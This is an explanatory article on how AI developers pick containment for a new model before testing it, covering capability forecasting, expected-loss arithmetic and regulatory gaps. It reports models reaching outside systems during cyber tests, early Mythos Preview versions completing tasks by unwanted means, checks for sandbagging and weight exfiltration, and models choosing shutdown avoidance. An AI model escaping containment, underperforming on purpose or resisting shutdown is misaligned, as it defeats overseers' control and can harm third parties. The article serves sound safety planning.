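# Deciding how to contain an AI model before its dangerous capabilities are known

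## Why containment has to be chosen before the tests are run

AI developers test new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, for dangerous capabilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results help developers decide on a model's containment, which covers the networks and tools it can reach, who may use it, how heavily its files are guarded, and how fast staff must be able to stop it. More capable models need stricter containment. The ordering problem is that developers can measure a model's capabilities only by running it, so they must choose its initial containment without those measurements.

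A newly trained model's first cyber test gives it a computer and a task, such as finding a weakness in a practice server. Before the test, an engineer has to decide whether that computer may connect to the internet. Real security work involves downloading tools and looking up documentation, so a skilled model may score badly without a connection. The connection will probably do no harm if the model is mediocre, but a very capable model could use it to attack strangers' computers. The test score would largely settle whether to allow the connection, but the engineer has to decide before the test is run.

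If containment is too loose, the harm may also be impossible to undo. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that the harm can fall on organisations that neither train, evaluate nor host the model, and that shutting the model down may not undo a change to someone else's system. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real case, in which OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work, during a test of maximum cyber capability.

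### From pretraining to release

A frontier model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Much of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks involve writing and executing code, so a model may be acting on computers well before anyone tests it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model could pursue unintended goals even at this stage. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints,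 and can test any of them.

The next stage is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Release to customers or the public comes last, after a wait that varies considerably. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait at roughly six months for GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside testers are known to have had three weeks of access, but OpenAI may have used the model internally for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, and only a small group of partners received it then. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed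 Doors*, expect developers to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems in-house, possibly for as long as those systems are in service.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an influential early plan for spreading tests along this line. That plan and what Anthropic has published about its own practice together give roughly the following order.

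| Stage | Tests that usually fall there |
|---|---|
| Before training | Tests of earlier and smaller models, used to forecast the new one |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Repeated tests of capability and behaviour on checkpoints |
| Just before internal deployment | A short review, where the developer has one |
| Internal deployment, before release | Fuller dangerous-capability tests, outside testers, monitoring of staff use |
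| After release | Monitoring, and new tests when users find new applications or the developer updates the model |

The short review is a recent addition. Anthropic described its first one in the April 2026 system card (the developer's technical report on a model) for Mythos Preview. With earlier models, staff could start using a checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Because Mythos Preview showed signs of strong ability, the company waited 24 hours before giving the first usable version access to tools that could act on internal systems. A small group ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for deliberate underperformance on the dangerous-capability tests, and had security specialists probe whether the model would try to copy out its own weights. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals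 and recommended going ahead.

The most concerning behaviour appeared later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic gave several reasons why the review had missed it. Some of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes many long sessions, and a 24-hour window encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Restricting access to a few people also conflicted with exposing the model to as many settings as it would meet in ordinary use. The test results that should guide containment therefore depend on the containment already in place, and a developer who starts with strict containment may end up with weaker evidence for relaxing it.

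### Safeguards, elicitation and thresholds

Safeguards here are training that makes a model refuse certain requests and filters that block them. They keep the model from using an ability on a user's behalf but don't remove the ability. In June 2026 Anthropic described a single new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. A test of Fable 5 could therefore give a low score for a skill that Mythos 5 readily shows. To measure the ability itself, testers use a reduced-safeguard model, a version without the usual refusals or filters that developers often call "helpful-only".

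Removing a model's refusals is seldom enough to show the most it can do. Testers also need elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Elicitation matters because abilities can go unnoticed for a long time. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. A developer who relied on a test without such prompting would have underestimated the model.

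Good elicitation also makes the run more dangerous. Lu explains that in ordinary service the safety controls are fully active and draw on evidence from earlier tests. During an evaluation, the testers may have switched some controls off, and new training may have produced abilities that nobody has seen. Testers typically give the model a goal without prescribing the method, so when one approach fails it can plan again, try another tool or look elsewhere. If the intended route is too hard, a route outside the test environment may become useful. Some test tasks are also dangerous in themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that measuring a dangerous capability might require prompting the model to carry out dangerous activities, including certain tasks in weapons development. The first serious test can therefore be riskier than much of the everyday use that follows, although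 it involves far fewer people.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such thresholds first among the components that company policies share. They are useful because they commit a developer to a response before it has a commercial reason to argue about one. But the developer has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and a promise to tighten containment afterward does not settle how to contain the model during the test.

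### Three harms that can occur before release

METR identified three ways a model can do serious harm before its release, even though members of the public cannot yet misuse it.

One risk is theft of the weights, which is possible as soon as a capable set of weights exists, even if nobody is running the model or training has been halted. METR notes that a company can stop the harm from customers or staff using a model by withdrawing their access, but the weights remain worth stealing. A thief can also get around the developer's safeguards, since further training can remove the model's refusals. Weight security (controls on who and what can read or copy the files) is the part of containment that addresses this risk.

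Insider misuse is a separate risk because employees and contractors have legitimate access, often to versions without refusals. Delaney and colleagues analyse this risk in terms of means, motive and opportunity. A powerful model provides the means. A developer can vet its staff, but it has more direct control over opportunity, through tiers of access, logs and monitoring. Kwon and Casper add that some internal users can rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other systems, so an employee could direct it to do something harmful, either carelessly or deliberately.

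The model may also take actions that nobody authorised, such as reaching a system outside the test or interfering with research code. METR was concerned about models that pursue goals of their own, but a model can cause this harm without doing so. Anthropic investigated the incidents involving early versions of Mythos Preview and was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete a user's task by unwanted means. Network isolation, restricted tools, monitoring and fast shutdown all address this risk, whatever the cause of the behaviour.

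These harms call for different measures, and the engineer's question about the internet mainly concerns the last one. Disconnecting the test machine protects other people's servers from the model. It does little to stop an employee from asking the model for help with an attack and taking the answer elsewhere. It also doesn't secure the weights, which may be on another machine. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, the computer that the model controlled was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights. A developer can therefore be strict about one kind of access and lax about another, so "high containment" means little unless someone specifies which harms it guards against.

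### Where the question came from

Philosophers wrote about confining an advanced AI years before one existed. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the "Oracle AI", a hypothetical system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even such a limited system would be hard to control.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how to build a container in which people could safely test a system whose motivations and capabilities they did not know. This is very nearly the problem of choosing containment before running the tests. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they agreed with critics that containment is not a long-term solution to AI safety, but saw it as a way for researchers to test and develop systems with more robust safety properties. They reported that essentially no work had gone into stopping a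 contained system from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet, though they expected existing cybersecurity tools to help.

By 2023 large general-purpose models existed, and attention had shifted from containing models to testing them. Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that developers must find out what a model can do and whether it is inclined to use those capabilities harmfully, and that the answers should inform decisions about training, deployment and security. They also recommended isolation, tight control of network access and rapid means of shutdown for any model "at risk of" showing dangerous capabilities, and they named insiders, outsiders and the model itself as possible sources of harm. They warned that a model might spread copies of itself during a badly managed test of whether it could, but this was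 one of several hazards they raised in a paper mostly about what evaluation could contribute.

Research on containment recommended strong containment for a system whose capabilities were unknown, while research on evaluation proposed measuring the system and fitting the protection to the result. A developer with many checkpoints to test would find the strongest containment burdensome to use every time, but if it chooses something weaker, it has to do so before it has the measurements.

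### Rules that begin at release

Testing a product before sale works well when the main risk is to the buyer, as with METR's examples of crash tests for cars and choking-hazard tests for toys. Kwon and Casper find that much of AI regulation has inherited this approach, along with the assumptions that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from outside use, and that legal duties begin when a product enters the market. A new AI model on a test machine has not entered the market, so those duties do not yet apply to it. METR prefers the comparison with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strong security measures are compulsory long before anyone uses the work.

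Extending the rules to internal deployment helps, but the first run can still fall outside them. Kwon and Casper's definition excludes systems that are still in development and not yet operational, so a first cyber test would happen before internal deployment begins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) counts internal testing as a form of internal use, which would bring the test under the rules. A law's wording can decide whether the test is covered. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier models, refers to reviewing protections when a developer decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but does not define "extensively". An afternoon's test by a handful of staff would be hard to describe as extensive use.

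METR proposed that developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. That is a better time to review access than just before release, because it comes before hundreds of employees and automated systems start to depend on the model. But an engineer still has to decide whether to give the model network access before its capabilities have been measured.

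The developer can split the decision into smaller ones, starting with a forecast of what the new model can do, based partly on earlier and smaller models. The forecast will be uncertain, so the developer also needs a way to pick a starting level of containment and a realistic idea of what the strictest level involves and costs. The developer can then run the tests from least to most dangerous, using each result to help set the conditions for the next. Before anyone considers loosening containment because of low scores, somebody has to judge whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. If training has continued in the meantime, the scores apply to an older checkpoint, and the developer has to decide when to test again.

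## Forecasting what a model can do before it runs

Until a new model runs, the best evidence about it comes from existing models. A developer can train much smaller versions by the same method, test them and extrapolate to the full-sized model. During the main training run, the developer can also test early checkpoints to estimate what the finished model will do.

The developer first predicts the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the amount of computation ("compute") that training will use. The developer then predicts scores on particular tests, using either the loss or a general capability score. Finally, someone has to judge whether a model with those scores would cross a capability threshold. Loss is closely related to compute, but test scores are much less closely related to loss, and there is no formula for judging whether the model would cross the threshold.

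### Predicting loss from compute

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Its loss is low if it usually gives a high probability to the fragment that actually comes next. Loss falls as compute grows, and researchers call the regular pattern of that fall a scaling law. One common form is

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is compute and L is loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses. The developer finds the values of a, b and c that best fit a set of small models, then puts in the compute planned for the large one.

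According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this method very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results from that run.

Such accuracy takes a lot of work. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and checked them on models with up to 268 million. Small models were very sensitive to training settings. The researchers could not fit a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 they fitted an accurate one. Even then, extrapolating much further than about one order of magnitude was risky.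 Separate estimates, each using 128 runs at each of four sizes, agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because small models give a poor estimate of the irreducible loss.

### Predicting test scores from loss

A developer can't tell from a forecast of loss whether a model can break into a server. OpenAI therefore tried to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate would follow a power law, much as loss does, and it recorded its predictions before training finished.

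OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. This seriously limits its use in containment decisions, because the most dangerous tasks may be ones that small models never complete.

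Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which predictability is lost. They measured how closely the results of five model families on each question in twelve multiple-choice tests followed compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they used the correct answer's share of the probability among the available choices instead, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that strong. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

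Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. A larger model might raise its probability for the correct answer from 20% to 35% and still get the question wrong, because its probability for a wrong answer has risen to 40%. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict both changes. Tests of hacking or laboratory planning are seldom multiple-choice, so this may not apply to them exactly, but many of them also reduce a long attempt to a pass or a fail.

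Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy or showed no trend. Results could also depend on small choices in the experiment. Scores on the CommonsenseQA test followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. These were ordinary academic tests, so the 39% figure can't be applied directly to cyber or biology tests. But a developer would be unwise to rely on a forecast for any test without first checking that scores on that test scale predictably.

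Forecasts can also fail when the training data change. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have similar capabilities, but only if they were pretrained on the same data. If a developer adds a lot of code to the data for its next model, the relationship between loss and hacking ability in its older models may not hold for the new one.

### Using a general capability score

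Forecasters can also work from a model's scores on other tests. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected results for 77 public models from 21 families. A model that did well on one ordinary test tended to do well on the others. A single general score accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three scores for about 97%.

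The researchers used log-odds to relate these scores to results on harder tests. If a model passes a fraction p of tasks, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, so the pass rate rises slowly near zero, faster in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Within a family of similarly trained models, the general score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

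Some model families got more ability out of the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues also calculated how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each of the others. This is a version of effective compute, or training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Forecasts from the capability scores were much more accurate than forecasts from raw compute.

They also tested the method on agents, which are models that act over many steps, often with tools. Using only results from weaker models, they accurately predicted GPT-4's overall score on two collections of agent tasks. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and by September had checked them against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted those results well, which is stronger evidence for the method than a good fit to old data.

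The method requires test results from the new model or from others in its family. If a developer has smaller models in the same family, it can extrapolate their general score to the new model's compute, but this adds another source of error. Otherwise, it has to run the new model on ordinary tests before it can forecast the results of dangerous-capability tests. The forecast is still useful because multiple-choice questions need no internet access or tools, but it comes too late to help the developer decide how to contain the first run.

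Forecasts also go out of date as developers find better ways to train models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high the best post-trained models score for a given amount of pretraining compute. They used models from one period to fit a line that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it on models from the next period. On four of six tests, the share of later models below the line was within two percentage points of 98%. A two-point error could still mean that twice as many models beat the line as expected. On difficult mathematics problems, the line kept rising, meaning that models with the same compute scored higher over time.

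Zhang and colleagues checked each forecast only at levels of compute that the earlier models had covered. Their results suggest that some forecasts hold for several months, but they don't show that the same forecasting method would work for a model much larger than any before it.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Some abilities have seemed to appear without warning. Models below a certain scale do no better than chance on a task, and above that scale performance rises rapidly. Researchers call these abilities "emergent" and disagree about whether the jumps are real.

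In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and others argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to about 60%. Someone who sees only the final score would see a leap, even though the underlying skill has improved gradually.

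In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues replied that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice. This is often true of dangerous tasks, since a cyberattack that fails at its last step may do little harm. They also found sudden improvement on two standard tests even when they used a smoother measure, the probability of the correct answer. Ruan and colleagues thought that some apparent jumps came from comparing too few models, because a steep but smooth curve looks like a break when only five models cover a huge range of compute. Using dozens of models, they could see the curve and could often predict its steep part from models that scored only slightly above chance.

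For a developer choosing containment, whether today's models give enough warning matters more than the shape of the curve. Snell and colleagues found a way to get some warning from models that still perform at chance. They fine-tuned small models (trained them further on examples of a particular task) and found that the ability then appeared earlier in pretraining, and earlier still with more examples. They measured this shift for different amounts of data and used the trend to estimate when the ability would appear in a model given only a few examples in its prompt.

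They fitted the method on checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and checked the predictions on models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, they predicted the point of improvement to within a small margin of loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method could predict it. On two tests, the method could predict improvements that took 4.3 and 3.9 times as much compute as the latest checkpoint it used, but on the other two only 2.3 and 1.9 times as much. A developer could therefore use it on checkpoints partway through a training run. But if the next model will use ten times as much compute as the last, forecasting from the last model would mean predicting further ahead than the method did on any test.

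Snell and colleagues also tried a harder set of programming problems. Even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, had a pass rate of only 0.16%. They estimated that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this because no larger Llama 2 model existed. They warned that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

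### Forecasting agents and rare behaviour

Agent tests are more relevant to a containment decision, because a model that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer has more ways to cause harm. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones, using data from 38 models and six ordinary tests.

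The best method predicted a general capability score from a model's release date, then predicted the test result from that score. Its typical error (root mean square) was 8.2 percentage points. A method that used Elo ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers, had an error of 9.5 points. Predicting the test result directly from compute gave an error of 11.9 points, and the worst of the six methods had an error of 19.7 points. Some of the forecasts looked only two months ahead, so errors over a year or more could be larger.

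The researchers then used the Elo method to forecast scores for January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software faults, they predicted 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with the best elicitation. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%. They suspected the gap on Cybench was smaller because people had put much less effort into drawing out models' cyber skills. If so, the public scores understated what the models could do, and forecasts based on those scores might too.

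They were much less certain about when models would match experts. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, their best guess was that models would reach the expert baseline in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is too wide to help predict whether a particular training run will produce an expert-level researcher.

Other forecasts concern behaviours that a model can already produce but rarely does. A test with 1,000 prompts may miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000, but a widely used model would produce it often. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful action, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

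In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated these risks without waiting for failures. They measured how likely the model was to produce the unwanted output for each prompt in a small test. They then took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, fitted a line after a logarithmic transformation, and extended it to estimate how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set was to produce that output.

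In one experiment on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. Their estimate was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across a wider range of conditions. Their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also forecast how often models would choose answers such as avoiding shutdown, but that experiment used multiple-choice questions and may not predict what agents do in practice.

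The method could help a developer decide whether to move from a small trial to wide internal use. It would be relevant to reviews like Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, which missed some behaviours partly because they were rare. But it requires a model that is already running, and it assumes that later prompts will resemble those in the trial. It does not predict how a larger model will behave, or what will happen when staff connect the same model to new tools.

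### From a score to a threshold

Even a perfect forecast of a test score wouldn't show how much harm a model could do. Developers describe thresholds by the harm involved, such as giving a novice substantial help with a weapon, while tests measure success on a limited set of tasks. Pimpale and colleagues treated 90% on Cybench as "an arbitrary marker of strong performance". That is reasonable for a forecasting study, but it doesn't establish what a model with that score could do to a real company.

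Testing a finished model doesn't always settle whether it has a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer working from a forecast has the same difficulty, and is also uncertain what the model's test scores will be.

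An invented example shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at passing 40% of a set of cyber tasks. It has trained three smaller models and tested them on the same tasks.

| Share of planned compute | Tasks passed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | −3.89 |
| 1% | 5% | −2.94 |
| 10% | 12% | −1.99 |
| 100% (forecast) | 26% | −1.04 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.95 to the log-odds. If the straight line continues, the full model will have log-odds of −1.04, or a pass rate of 26%, which is below the 40% threshold. If the forecast is off by up to one unit of log-odds in either direction, the pass rate could be anywhere from 11% to 49%. It would reach the threshold if the log-odds were just 0.64 higher than forecast.

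The one-unit margin is an assumption, and a real developer should base its margin on how far its past forecasts missed. Ordinary bad luck could still cause a large error. If the set contains 100 tasks, the smallest model passed two of them. If it had passed only one, the line would be steeper and the forecast would rise to 36%, while three passes would lower the forecast to 21%. The forecast also depends on the choice of curve, and a straight line through the percentages themselves gives only 16%.

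With a threshold of 40%, the developer can't conclude from this forecast that the model is safe to run with lighter containment. The most likely result is below the threshold, but a result above it is well within the range of error. The developer therefore has to plan containment for the first run assuming that the model may cross the threshold.

### What a forecast leaves out

The 26% in the example also depends on the full model having the same training and tools as the small ones. In practice it may get much more help. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer. A forecast based only on pretraining compute leaves out these improvements.

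Reinforcement learning and other post-training improve some abilities more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that models straight out of pretraining scored close to the best post-trained models on tests of knowledge, but well below them on mathematics and following instructions. A developer who tests a pretraining checkpoint might therefore get a fair idea of what the finished model will know about biology, but badly underestimate how well it will plan or solve problems.

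Tools and instructions can make as much difference as a new model. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set-up with a limit of 50 messages, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public set-up using the same model solved 62%, a gain of about 1.2 in log-odds. If better tools produced the same gain in the invented cyber example, the forecast would rise from 26% to 54%, well over the threshold.

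Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that improve by reasoning for longer. A developer could underestimate its full model in the same way if it gave its small models an hour per task and then let the full model work for a week.

A developer can predict some of these gains if it includes them from the start. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to forecast how much stronger ones would benefit from reasoning step by step, or from making several attempts and taking the most common answer. A developer can likewise give its small models the post-training, tools and time planned for the large one, and fit the line to those results. This doesn't help predict gains from techniques not yet invented, or from training that continues after the forecast. OpenAI underestimated one of its own research models in 2026.

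Forecasts can also be too high, as OpenAI found with the easiest HumanEval problems, and the developer may then use containment it didn't need. Forecasting an ability is hardest when small models show no sign of it. A score of zero has no finite log-odds, so the developer can't fit a trend line. Zero passes in 100 attempts could easily come from a model with a true pass rate of 1% or 2%, and that rate may already be rising with compute. Fine-tuning the small models might reveal the ability early, as it did for Snell and colleagues. If it doesn't, the developer still can't assume that a model with ten times the compute will also score zero.

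## Choosing a starting level when the forecast is uncertain

In the forecasting example, the new model would most likely pass 26% of the cyber tasks, but it would cross the 40% threshold if the forecast were too low by more than 0.64 in log-odds. If the developer's past forecasting errors follow a bell curve and 95% of them were smaller than one unit of log-odds, the chance of crossing the threshold is roughly one in ten. The right starting level depends on how bad it would be to contain the model too loosely or too strictly.

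### Expected loss

The usual way to compare such risks is to multiply the probability of each harm by its size. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI and cyber risk, notes that this expected-loss approach is standard in security economics. To apply it to containment, the developer sorts the possible models into capability tiers and calculates, for each containment level k,

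L(k) = c(k) + Σ p(i) × b(i, k) × h(i)

The term c(k) is the burden of level k itself, including money, delay and any work that staff can't do under it. For each tier i, p(i) is the probability that the model belongs to that tier, b(i, k) is the chance that a model in that tier causes a breach under level k, and h(i) is the harm from that breach. Σ means the developer adds up the results for all the tiers. The best level has the lowest total.

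The numbers below are invented for illustration. The one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold consists of a 9% chance of high capability and a 1% chance of critical capability. Costs and harms are in the same units, perhaps millions of dollars, and cover the first three months of work with the model.

| | Ordinary | High | Critical | Cost of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of tier | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
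| Harm from a breach | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | |
| Breach chance, standard containment | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Breach chance, strict containment | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Breach chance, strictest containment | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 20 |

Under standard containment, the ordinary tier contributes 0.90 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009, the high tier 0.9, and the critical tier 50. The same calculation for the other levels gives these totals.

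| Level | Cost | Expected harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Strict | 5 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| Strictest | 20 | 1.0 | 21.0 |

Strict containment has the lowest expected loss. The strictest level would prevent a further 9.1 units of expected harm, but it would increase other losses by 15 units.

### How the answer depends on the critical tier

Almost all the expected harm comes from the critical tier, even though the model has only a 1% chance of belonging to it. The strictest level becomes the best choice if that probability rises above about 1.7%, and standard containment does if it falls below about 0.1%. The developer needs only enough evidence to place the probability in one of these ranges, but a forecast based on a few small models can't reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance, a difference that would change the decision here. Underestimating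 the harm would matter just as much, because the strictest level would be the best choice even at a probability of 1% if a critical breach would do 17,000 units of harm.

The formula also treats a certain loss of 50 units as equivalent to a 1-in-200 chance of losing 10,000. Many organisations would pay extra to avoid the large loss, so *The Security Cost of Intelligence* treats expected loss as a lower bound on what the risk costs them. The paper also finds that a firm may be better off not deploying AI at all if a breach would be severe enough relative to the firm's readiness. A developer could similarly leave the model switched off until better containment is available. In the example, this would be the best choice if waiting cost less than 15.1 units.

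The starting level should also depend on how much the model will be used. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for businesses, calculates annual loss as L = Nq(1 − d)l, where N is the number of actions a year, q is the share that go wrong, d is the share of those failures that controls contain, and l is the loss from each uncontained failure. In one of its examples, a small pilot needs no containment, but the full-scale version needs controls that contain about 75% of failures, and reviewing a sample of cases contains only about 31%. Similarly, controls that are adequate for ten testers could be inadequate when a developer lets a thousand employees use the same model.

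### What a first test is worth

So far the developer has had to choose one level and keep it. It could instead run a short test under the strictest containment and use the result to choose the level for later work. Suppose the test costs 2 units and flags 90% of critical models and 10% of the others. The developer keeps the strictest containment if the test flags the model and moves to strict containment if it doesn't.

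The test flags 10.8% of models, and most of these are false alarms. Containment costs 8.6 on average, including the fee. Expected harm is 2.0, about half of it from critical models that the test misses. The expected loss is therefore about 10.6, compared with 15.1 for strict containment without a test. The 10.6 excludes the risk of a breach during the test. Even if the test carried as much risk as three months of work under the strictest containment, the total would rise only to 11.6.

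The test helps by changing the probability that the model is critical. A flag raises it from 1% to 8.3%, well into the range where the strictest level is best. A pass lowers it to about 0.11%, which is still just above the range where standard containment is best, so passing even a fairly good test does not justify dropping to the lowest level.

The benefit shrinks quickly as the test gets worse. If it catches only 50% of critical models, the expected loss is 14.1. Below about 39%, running the test adds more to the expected loss than it removes. Below about 17%, the test would not help even if running it added nothing to the loss, because a flag would be such weak evidence that strict containment would remain the best choice. A developer may have trouble telling how good its test is, since a test can miss an ability that the testers failed to draw out. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous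 capabilities* (2024) therefore treats a test result as an estimate of the least a model can do.

Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) measures it as the reduction in expected later costs that a test brings, before subtracting the test's fee. In the study, seven language models decided whether to pay for a test before acting. In 17 of the 74 scenarios, neither available test would have reduced later costs. The models often tested when they shouldn't have, and 61 of their 108 unnecessary tests had no value. A developer can avoid this mistake by writing down, before a test begins, which results would change the containment level. If none would, the test may still be useful for research, but it can't help with this decision.

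The example's assumption that the developer would run the test under the strictest containment also needs an argument. Suppose the test takes a tenth of the three months and its fee of 2 is the cost of the strictest level for that time. Running it under strict containment would cost 0.5. If the test carried only a tenth of the period's breach risk, strict containment would be the cheaper choice for the test as well. The strictest level is better if the test carries more than about a sixth of the risk, which is quite plausible because a serious test can be riskier than everyday use. The case for starting at the maximum is therefore stronger for a short, intensive period of testing than for the months of routine work afterward.

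### Limits on acceptable risk

A plan can have the lowest expected loss and still carry a chance of disaster that the public would not accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set direct limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Across industries and countries, the limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion.

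Suppose the developer in the example will accept at most a 1-in-2,000 chance of a critical breach. Strict containment without a test carries a 1-in-1,000 chance, which is above the limit. The strictest level meets the limit, at 1 in 10,000. Testing first brings the chance to about 1 in 5,300, again ignoring the test itself, so the developer can meet the limit without keeping every model at the strictest level.

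Companies in many industries must also keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is more demanding than minimising expected loss. Moving from strict to strictest containment costs 15 units and prevents 9.1 units of expected harm, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a ratio of less than two to one is hard to call grossly disproportionate. Compared with testing first, however, using the strictest level throughout costs 11.4 units more and prevents only about one more unit of harm. A regulator could much more easily accept that ratio as a reason not to reduce the risk further.

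Koessler and colleagues do not think estimates of AI risk are reliable enough to settle such decisions alone. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. A developer should likewise be wary of treating 15.1 and 21.0 as measurements. The calculation is more useful for finding out which assumptions would change the decision. In this example, the assumptions that matter most are the probability and harm of the critical tier.

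### The case for always starting at the maximum

Some people argue that developers should skip the calculation and put every new model under the strictest containment until tests show that it needs less, mainly because some harms are irreversible. A developer that starts too strictly loses time and money but can loosen containment later, whereas it may not get a chance to correct containment that was too loose.

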